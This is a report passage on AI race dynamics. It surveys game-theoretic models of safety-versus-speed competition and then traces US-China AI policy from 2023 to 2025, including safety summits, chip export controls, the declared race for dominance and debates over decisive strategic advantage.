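*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first of these models. It was a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal published it in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the probability that the AI works as intended equals that team's safety level, whatever precautions the other teams took. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%.

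A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The leading team wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken. If it leads in capability by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The second team stays behind as long as s − Δ is at most (1 − e)s, that is, as long as s is at most Δ/e. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the winner's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity. If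 the lead is larger than enmity, the winner takes full precautions.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which is the capability gap of 0.3 divided by the enmity. Its score, capability minus safety, is then 0.3. The laggard could match that score by cutting its safety to 0.3, but winning that way would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.6). If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by losing. So the leader stays at 0.6, and the race ends in disaster 40% of the time.

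Both teams would prefer that both take full precautions. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, while the laggard's would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. But if the leader took full precautions, the laggard would do better by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7 and winning, so the leader has to cut its safety too.

This supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument for racing, since a longer lead does increase safety. It also implies that two exactly matched teams will take no precautions, no matter how slight their enmity is.

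To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. They compared teams that knew nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that knew only their own and teams that knew everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
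|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it, so the authors recommend encouraging teams to merge. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

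"Racing to the Precipice" reports a surprising finding about information: it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or just endanger a race it was already winning. The paper suggests that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Knowing every team's capability is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own when enmity is total, but it can be safer when enmity and µ are both low, as in the last row.

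### How the model treats disaster

Because victory is worth 1 and disaster 0, enmity is the ratio of the prize to what the winner would lose in a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues kept the loss from disaster fixed and varied enmity only up to 1, the point at which defeat is as bad as disaster. They mention that teams might hate each other enough to prefer disaster to defeat, but leave that case out.

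The model can therefore represent higher stakes only as a larger prize, which either reduces safety or leaves it unchanged. At an enmity of 1, a team facing defeat has nothing more to lose, so it will accept any risk for a chance of winning. Much of the pessimism in the model's results comes from this choice. The same formula also has a more hopeful reading, which the paper does not explore. If a disaster became twice as bad while the prize stayed the same, enmity would halve. With a lead of 0.3, a fall in enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the winner's safety from 0.3 to 0.6.

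In the model, even the prospect of a terrible disaster would not restrain two evenly matched teams, because the winner's safety is zero whenever its lead is zero. Real research depends partly on luck, but the model assumes that the highest score always wins, so the tiniest cut in safety can turn a tie into a victory.

### Decisive races and what rivals know

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model. Two states compete for a powerful and dangerous military technology, and the state with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. It wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the race's decisiveness, which determines how much a lead matters.

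If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when decisiveness is 1, to 65% when it is 6, and to 88% when it is 20. As decisiveness increases without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a given cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that don't know each other's capabilities. For states that do, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one close to a lottery. In their simulations of that case, risk rises steeply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once decisiveness exceeds about 20. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months might be enough implies that the AI race is highly decisive. A state that believes him has more reason to cut safety, whether or not he is right.

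Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart have less reason to cut corners. The laggard sees that doing so would probably not help, and the leader sees that it has room to be careful. States that are close together cut more corners, because each sees that a small advantage gained this way might win the race. When capabilities are secret, a weak state may take risks against a rival it had no hope of beating, and two strong, evenly matched states may both be careful because neither knows how close the other is.

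Which effect is larger depends on how much a small cut in safety helps a competitor. In one simulation with high enmity, public information was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. As a race becomes less decisive, closely matched rivals who know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because cutting corners no longer wins the race. States that know only their own capability adjust much more slowly.

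This revises the 2013 warning that information is dangerous. Knowing one's own capability still never makes a race safer than complete ignorance. But telling rivals about each other may be useful early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and harmful near the end, when both sides can see how to finish.

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this to the missile gap and suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up. However, the build-up continued after satellites had shown that there was no gap.

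They also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending far more to finish quickly. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which would also explain much of this change.

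In the paper's model, enmity between two states may be high because they are old enemies or because the technology would greatly change the balance of power between them. Even bitter enemies would not risk much to be first with a slightly better fighter jet. Enmity in the second sense is the size of the prize, and a larger prize leads states to choose less safety or leaves their choice unchanged.

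In another version, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. States then take fewer precautions, because a careful state slows itself down while its rival gets some of the benefit. This version probably fits AI better, since several developers train and test powerful models at once.

### When the laggard gambles

In the 2013 model, a longer lead makes a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) finds that this may not hold if states can wait. In its model, two states learn more about a technology over time, and in each period each state decides whether to deploy it or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster. Victory is worth 0, disaster −1 and defeat −e, where e is enmity and always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

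If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits. A gap between leader and laggard is then safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, the laggard gambles by deploying it at once. The leader may then hurry as well, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. The race then becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because the laggard can get the same performance from a technology it understands better.

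Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on precautions therefore works only if the laggard doesn't gamble in the meantime. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. They would rather see the rivals' enmity reduced, and in their model higher enmity never lowers the risk.

Safer technology can raise the risk of a disaster. In one calculation, where enmity is 0.3, the states' behaviour depends on the chance that deploying the most powerful version available to a state will cause a disaster. If that chance is above about 20%, neither state deploys its most powerful version until it has completely mastered the technology. Below about 17%, both deploy it immediately. A safety improvement that reduced the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more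 likely overall. Further improvements would lower the risk again, because both states would already be deploying early.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another working paper, named for the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a bargain that might prevent such a race. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer because both sides gain from keeping it. But when the rewards of technological dominance are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

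### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that teams copy whoever is doing well, whereas all the models above assume that teams calculate their best move. Its race consists of a number of development steps. Each step brings in some income, and the first team to finish takes a large prize. Safe teams pay for precautions at every step, while unsafe teams skip them and move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Some teams are always safe, others are always unsafe, and a third group starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move. Other researchers later had people and AI models play this race.

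In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way, so speed matters more than almost anything else. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe development spreads unless the chance of disaster is above 78%. But the teams would be better off if they all developed safely whenever that chance is above 33%. Between 33% and 78%, they therefore end up in a race that leaves all of them worse off.

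At the lower figure, the risk of disaster exactly offsets the gain from speed. Unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their winnings only if they avoid disaster, and 1.5 multiplied by a two-thirds chance of avoiding it is 1. The upper figure is higher because it also reflects how teams split the prize. Two teams of the same kind share it, but an unsafe team takes all of it from a safe one. Over one race against each kind of opponent, an unsafe team therefore wins three times as much of the prize as a safe team, on top of its gain from speed. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper figure rises to 94% because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe.

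In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and teams depend on the income from each step. A team caught developing unsafely loses its income for that step. Safe development spreads in these races unless disaster is unlikely and unsafe teams are rarely caught.

The effect of the prize depends on its size divided by the number of steps in the race, so a tenfold larger prize has roughly the same effect as a race one tenth as long. If developers decide that AI is worth far more than they had thought, they may start treating a long race like a short one. But once the prize is much larger than the income along the way, increasing it further makes no difference, and the two thresholds depend only on how much speed a team gains by being unsafe.

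Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes leave risk-taking alone or even encourage it. However, they measure welfare as the average payoff of the teams, which leaves out everyone else a disaster might harm.

A follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), modeled a race in which teams could make each other a binding promise beforehand to develop safely. A team that broke its promise was slowed down as a penalty, while a team that made no promise could take risks freely. Where unsafe development had been spreading against the teams' common interest, these promises reduced it more than punishment alone did. They also didn't suppress risk-taking where it benefited the teams. The arrangement depends on somebody being able to detect a broken promise and slow the offender down, which would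 be difficult when the offender is a powerful state.

### The prize and the shared loss in these models

In all these models, a larger prize either increases the danger of a race or leaves it unchanged. One remedy is to make the prize smaller. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the 2013 model by having every firm pledge to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes.

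In the example of two teams with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose each team promises to donate half of its winnings, and both value the donated money at 80% of what it would be worth in their own hands. The gap between winning and losing then shrinks enough for the leader to take full precautions. Even after the donation, the leader's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the laggard's rises from 0.3 to 0.65.

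Bova and colleagues also find that firms are more willing to sign the pledge when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from ending it. Among these early models, this is the clearest case of danger leading rivals to cooperate. But the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and a winner might become powerful enough to ignore the courts. Profits are also easier to share than military dominance, so the pledge suits companies better than states.

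The models cover the shared loss from a disaster in much less detail. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary the size of this loss in one extension and find that safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the average loss increases. They use the extension to compare types of government because they expect democracies to care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster. In this extension, a democracy facing a less careful autocracy cuts its own safety, so the shared loss restrains a state less when its rival fears it less.

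Han and colleagues tested a shared disaster more directly, by letting an unsafe team's accident also destroy its safe opponent's winnings. In short races this changed little, since a safe team facing an unsafe one had hardly any winnings to lose. In long races unsafe development became more common, because caution no longer protected a team's income. This suggests that a shared loss can make rivals more reckless, but the result depends on the assumption that a disaster destroys only what the teams have earned from the race. A country could also lose its population or its independence, which it had before the race began.

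In most of these models, teams also can't stop or decline to build AI and can choose only how carefully to build it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that staying out might sometimes be a state's best choice. The basic versions of their model and the 2013 one have only one equilibrium for any given set of conditions, so whether the rivals trust each other makes no difference. A stag hunt has at least two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race.

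Stafford and colleagues found something like a stag hunt. When the temptation to cut corners was moderate, each state would avoid the riskier versions of the technology only if it expected the other to do the same. They assumed that the states would always settle on the safest equilibrium and did not explain how rivals who distrust each other would reach it. Researchers returned to this problem in 2025 and 2026 with models in which a catastrophe can be much worse than losing the race.

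## Governments between safety summits and a declared race, 2023 to 2025

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, governments began to treat advanced AI as both a shared danger and an advantage they could lose. Over the next two years, the United States and China signed a declaration about catastrophic risks, held one official meeting on them and agreed on one principle about nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the United States tried to keep the best AI chips out of China, and in 2025 the US government announced that the country was in a race for global dominance in AI.

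### Summits and talks

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in backing a declaration that presented AI risk as a danger they shared. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), they warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they acknowledged that AI might not stay aligned with human intentions.

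The promises were much weaker than the warning. The signatories resolved to study the risks together, act on them "as appropriate" and meet again the following year, while each country remained free to regulate in its own way. No government had to limit, test or report on any AI model. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and ten companies backed cooperation on safety testing. *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023) does not list China as a participant. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced mainly voluntary commitments by companies.

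Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, again without China. The institutes could test a company's unreleased models only if the company agreed, and they could not stop a release. But they gave governments staff who can judge what a model is able to do, and any later agreement would need such staff.

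Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the AI safety institutes made much progress in 18 months, working with leading developers on ways to test whether models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In February 2025 he attended the launch of a Chinese counterpart, a network of AI safety organizations. That month Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

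Direct talks between Washington and Beijing achieved less. At a meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), they exchanged views on managing these risks, and the Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI, an apparent reference to the chip controls. The two governments published separate statements and announced no agreement. They did not hold a second meeting before Biden left office.

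In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and the newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed it. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter pointed out that China had refused a similar pledge in Seoul a few months earlier. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, replied only that the two governments had not reached this agreement at Woodside. He also said that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and had no assurance that President-elect Donald Trump would carry out the agreement.

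The two presidents did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. They also did not mention AI in early-warning systems, which could also mislead a leader into launching missiles. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own forces in 2022, so it gave up nothing. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the two countries' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security, though he admits it may sound like an easy one.

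Agreement was easy mainly because neither government expected to gain much by letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would feel the same. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision, and they think a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar.

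### Why the United States restricted chips

The US chip controls began on 7 October 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley summit and several weeks before ChatGPT's release. Developers train their largest models on thousands of specialized chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. The Commerce Department required licences to export the most advanced of these chips to China, along with equipment for making them. It tightened the rules several times, then began to loosen some of them in 2025.

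| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most advanced AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, which covered chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the old ones | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restrictions on many more Chinese companies, more equipment and advanced memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
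| April 2025 | A block on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the January 2025 system | Looser |
| July 2025 | A promise to allow H20 sales again | Looser |

The January 2025 system went furthest. It also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and that a thief could copy, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the system just before companies would have had to comply.

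Officials did not cite a belief in AGI when they explained the 2022 export controls. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, stated that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve military planning and to commit human rights abuses. The bureau also mentioned China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but only as one of several concerns.

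Three weeks earlier, Sullivan had given the broader reasoning in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, but he said that in advanced chips it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) recounts that Commerce officials repeated the phrase when they explained the controls. Sullivan described the stakes in ordinary terms, as new industries, economic growth and better weapons. He put biotechnology and clean energy beside computing as the technologies that would matter most.

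Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the chip controls were sensible without any assumption about AGI, because China could use the same chips for work on codes and nuclear weapons. But he also describes a small group of officials who arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that AI would transform national security and that computing power would drive its progress. Research published in 2020 had shown that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, which gave the group a reason to restrict chips rather than, for instance, data.

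In 2022 Sullivan assembled a planning exercise on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, with the arrival of AGI as one possibility, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Officials who took AGI seriously may also have preferred to talk about nuclear weapons, which were more likely to persuade sceptical colleagues. The stated reasons could therefore be true but omit part of the motive.

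By October 2023, the US government was citing the most advanced AI as a reason for its export controls. Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce official, says in WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules* that the government wanted to limit China's access to dangerous capabilities that future models might have, and to keep a relative advantage in AI for military purposes. The law firm Baker McKenzie likewise lists frontier AI that could improve weapons of mass destruction among the government's concerns. Commerce officials were worried about what China would do with powerful AI, not about an accident that would hurt both countries.

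The export controls are better evidence of what officials believed than any summit declaration because they cost money. They closed much of a very large market to Nvidia and other American companies, and Triolo puts the cost of the disruption to the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. The government still stopped well short of seeking the largest possible lead. Buchanan would have liked to be more aggressive. The administration could have imposed a near-total ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, but it negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies also make the equipment. Buchanan's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, notes that exports of such equipment to China doubled after the controls took effect. If the government had been certain that AI would decide everything, it would probably have accepted a worse quarrel with its allies.

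The controls did not amount to racing in the strict sense either, because they slowed China down without leading any American developer to give up safety. In the 2013 race model, they would even make the race safer by lengthening the leader's lead. Buchanan defends the controls as a way to gain time, which is wasted if nobody uses it. But he mainly wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use that time to adopt AI, whereas the leader in the model uses its lead to take precautions.

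### Officials who feared both outcomes

Some of the same officials handled both the rivalry and the cooperation. Tarun Chhabra, who was in the small group behind the chip controls, co-led the American delegation in Geneva. At the Lima briefing on the nuclear statement, Sullivan also defended the controls and said the administration would urge Trump's team to keep them.

In January 2025, with three days left in office, Sullivan warned that the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said he feared that AI would put extremely powerful weapons into many more hands, destroy jobs and spread misinformation. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and also thought Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework. He later summed up this approach on the podcast *The Cognitive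 Revolution* as "compete like hell" while managing the competition so it did not become a conflict.

Officials have to choose between pursuing the prize and avoiding the shared loss when the two require different policies. In Geneva, China objected to American restrictions, but the United States kept them. There is no public sign that Biden's officials offered to relax the chip controls in return for safety commitments, or that China offered such commitments. The Axios reporters write that Biden's senior aides told them privately that every move was meant to keep China from winning, and that basically nothing else mattered. Their account is consistent with the administration's actions, though anonymous officials may exaggerate their toughness to journalists.

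At home, Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to inform the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed making this reporting regular. The order added paperwork and reduced developers' secrecy somewhat, but it hardly slowed them. It was still the closest the US government came in these years to requiring restraint that would set developers back.

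### A declared race

On 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima statement, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Aschenbrenner's essays had already made the comparison with the wartime bomb project familiar. The commission cannot spend money or bind anyone, and Congress did not create the programme. But an official body had now made reaching AGI first a national goal in its advice, which the Commerce Department had not done when it restricted chips.

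Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. The revocation was closer than the chip controls to racing in the strict sense, because it removed a safety measure in the name of faster innovation. It removed little, however, because the Commerce Department had not yet finalized its reporting rule. Rivalry with China was only part of the reason for the revocation. The Republican Party had promised during the campaign to repeal the order. Axios reported that Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who worked with Trump's transition team, feared Biden's officials would strangle AI start-ups and leave the technology to a few large companies.

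On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had appeared a few months earlier, and DeepSeek published the weights so that anyone could run it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call, and Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik. R1 made the idea of a close race much easier to believe, but it could not have caused the revocation or the commission's proposal, which both came before the panic.

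As with Sputnik, people drew the conclusions they already favoured. Amodei argued that R1 was about as good as one would expect from a company catching up, yet cited it as a reason to tighten the chip controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Triolo took R1 as evidence that the controls had not stopped Chinese companies from building advanced AI. OpenAI suggested, without publishing its evidence, that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of an OpenAI model. The controls may well have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it, in which case Clark and Triolo were both right.

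In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if China has drawn level with the United States, the United States has less reason to race than before. The common view in Washington was that a closer race called for a greater effort. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent who starts ten miles from it, might reasonably run. If both begin at the starting line, they would do better to call off the race. Goldstein and Salib add that if a large lead is worth disproportionately more than a small one, a country gains least from extra effort when it is level with its rival. The rival can also match that effort.

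This seems to conflict with the 2013 model, in which evenly matched teams take the greatest risks. The result differs because Goldstein and Salib allow the runners to cancel the race. However, once both agree to stand still, either can collect the $50 million by breaking the agreement and running. Parity therefore makes a truce more attractive than a race, but each runner is still tempted to break it.

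One proposed solution is a laboratory that the United States and China would own and govern jointly. As long as it remained the best in the world, each government would have less to fear from the other's secret projects and less need to inspect them. But a government that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to keep its best researchers at home, which could erode the lead that the arrangement depends on.

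The Trump administration moved in the other direction. At the third major summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The declaration required no restraint, so declining to sign it was hardly a rejection of restraint. The British government complained that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security. Triolo, who took part in the summit, thinks that it partly sidelined the people who work on AI safety. Because refusing to sign required no sacrifice, Vance's speech is better evidence than the refusal of how the administration saw the stakes.

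On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Rendall and colleagues cite its aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem would be able to set global standards and would gain economic and military benefits. The plan also told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to support research on controlling AI. It recommended stronger enforcement of the chip controls and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international organizations, but did not seek an agreement with China on the dangers of AI.

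In the same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This makes little sense if the first country to reach AGI will dominate the other, because the chips would help China get there, but it makes more sense if the prize is a share of the world market. Andreessen had similarly told Sullivan that a national security adviser should want the world's AI applications to run on "American rails". Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of the controls, which continued with a more powerful Nvidia chip that December, as a sign that the government had not consistently adopted a racing posture, though it may have been competing for market share instead.

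Three days after the American plan appeared, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It called for common safety standards, a leading role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries to build and use AI. Li also proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation. The plan's tone was very different from Washington's, but it did not oblige China to slow down, share information or accept inspections.

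As the main target of the chip controls, China also had reasons besides fear of a disaster to promote cooperation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 aimed to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). It also condemned the use of technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. Xi announced the initiative the week the United States first tightened the controls.

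### Whether China was racing

American calls for a race usually assumed that China was already racing. Rendall and colleagues find little evidence of this. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that, at least in public, China did not obviously talk or act as if it meant to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the claim that China was racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance came almost entirely from people and organizations associated with the United States.

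Triolo adds that China's most advanced models come from civilian companies that have little or no connection to the armed forces and concentrate on civilian uses. Government policy also emphasized adoption. In August 2025, under its "AI Plus" policy, China set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It set no comparable public target for AGI. DeepSeek also gave its rivals its best work by publishing R1's weights, which a company seeking a decisive lead would be unlikely to do.

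Chinese developers' civilian status does not show that there is no race, because civilian companies also build the most advanced models in the United States. Triolo's claim about military connections is disputed, since an American official alleged in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces. Public statements also cannot rule out a secret programme.

Several Chinese companies said they wanted to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described it as the company's goal. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that led past AGI to superintelligence. The Chinese government had also announced a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry in May 2024 (Werner, 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*).

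These sums are large, but Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. The chip fund was China's third in a decade, so China wanted to make its own chips before the American controls and the excitement about AGI, and it would want chips for phones, cars and weapons in any case.

But a country may spend less on a race because it cannot buy what it needs. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Spending figures alone therefore cannot show whether China chose not to race or was unable to. The adoption targets are better evidence of a choice, although a government with few advanced chips would also have reason to make the most of the AI it already had.

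Most plausibly, some Chinese companies were trying to build AGI, as American companies were, while the Chinese government cared more about using AI throughout the economy and making its own chips. An American official could reasonably regard this as serious competition, but it was not the national race to superintelligence that the commission's proposal implied.

### How an imagined race can become real

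A mistaken belief that China is racing could lead China to start. Werner points out that when American companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently, Chinese leaders can hear them too. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have good reason to try to catch up or to stop the United States from gaining that dominance, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan.

The payoff table from the start of this report shows how this could happen. Suppose Chinese leaders value the prize at 4 and the shared loss at 3. If they think there is an 80% chance that the United States will show restraint, their expected payoff is −1 from restraint and −1.4 from racing, so they hold back. If American talk of winning lowers their estimate to 50%, their expected payoff is −2.5 from restraint and −2 from racing, so they race, although nothing about AI has changed. They may also come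 to accept the American view of the prize. If they then value it at 10, racing is better whatever they expect the United States to do.

Xiao adds that race talk makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without seeming to concede an advantage. American chip controls can also help a rival race. Triolo argues that they gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips and equipment, and he notes that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt largely agrees. China also responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. American officials could then treat China's reaction as evidence that they were right to impose the controls.

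Some of those who warn of a race benefit from it. Werner argues that AI companies stress competition with China because almost nothing else wins support from both American parties for public investment, and because it helps them avoid unwelcome regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats, though they accept that some of the people involved probably believe what they say. A self-interested warning may also be correct, and ignoring a real Chinese programme could be a much worse mistake than believing in an imaginary one.

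But the effect that Werner feared was not obvious by the end of the period. In 2026, after almost four years of chip controls and more than a year of open calls for dominance, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may not have believed the American claims about the prize, or may have believed them but lacked the chips to act on them.

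## The argument over decisive advantage, 2024 to 2026

The Americans who called for a race assumed that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers who accepted this assumption recommended incompatible policies. Some wanted to win the race, some wanted to call it off, and others proposed that rivals threaten to wreck any project that came close to winning. A few other researchers doubted the assumption.

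### A lead that buys safety

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness*, which appeared in June 2024, runs roughly as follows.

1. A state with superintelligence could dominate every state without it, including nuclear powers.
2. China can compete to build it first.
3. If an authoritarian government won, its rule might never end.
4. No treaty would hold during the race, because breaking it would pay too well.
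5. Keeping superintelligence under control may require a slowdown at the critical moment, and only a country with a comfortable lead can afford one.

He concludes that the United States must lead by a wide margin, and that this is also the safest course.

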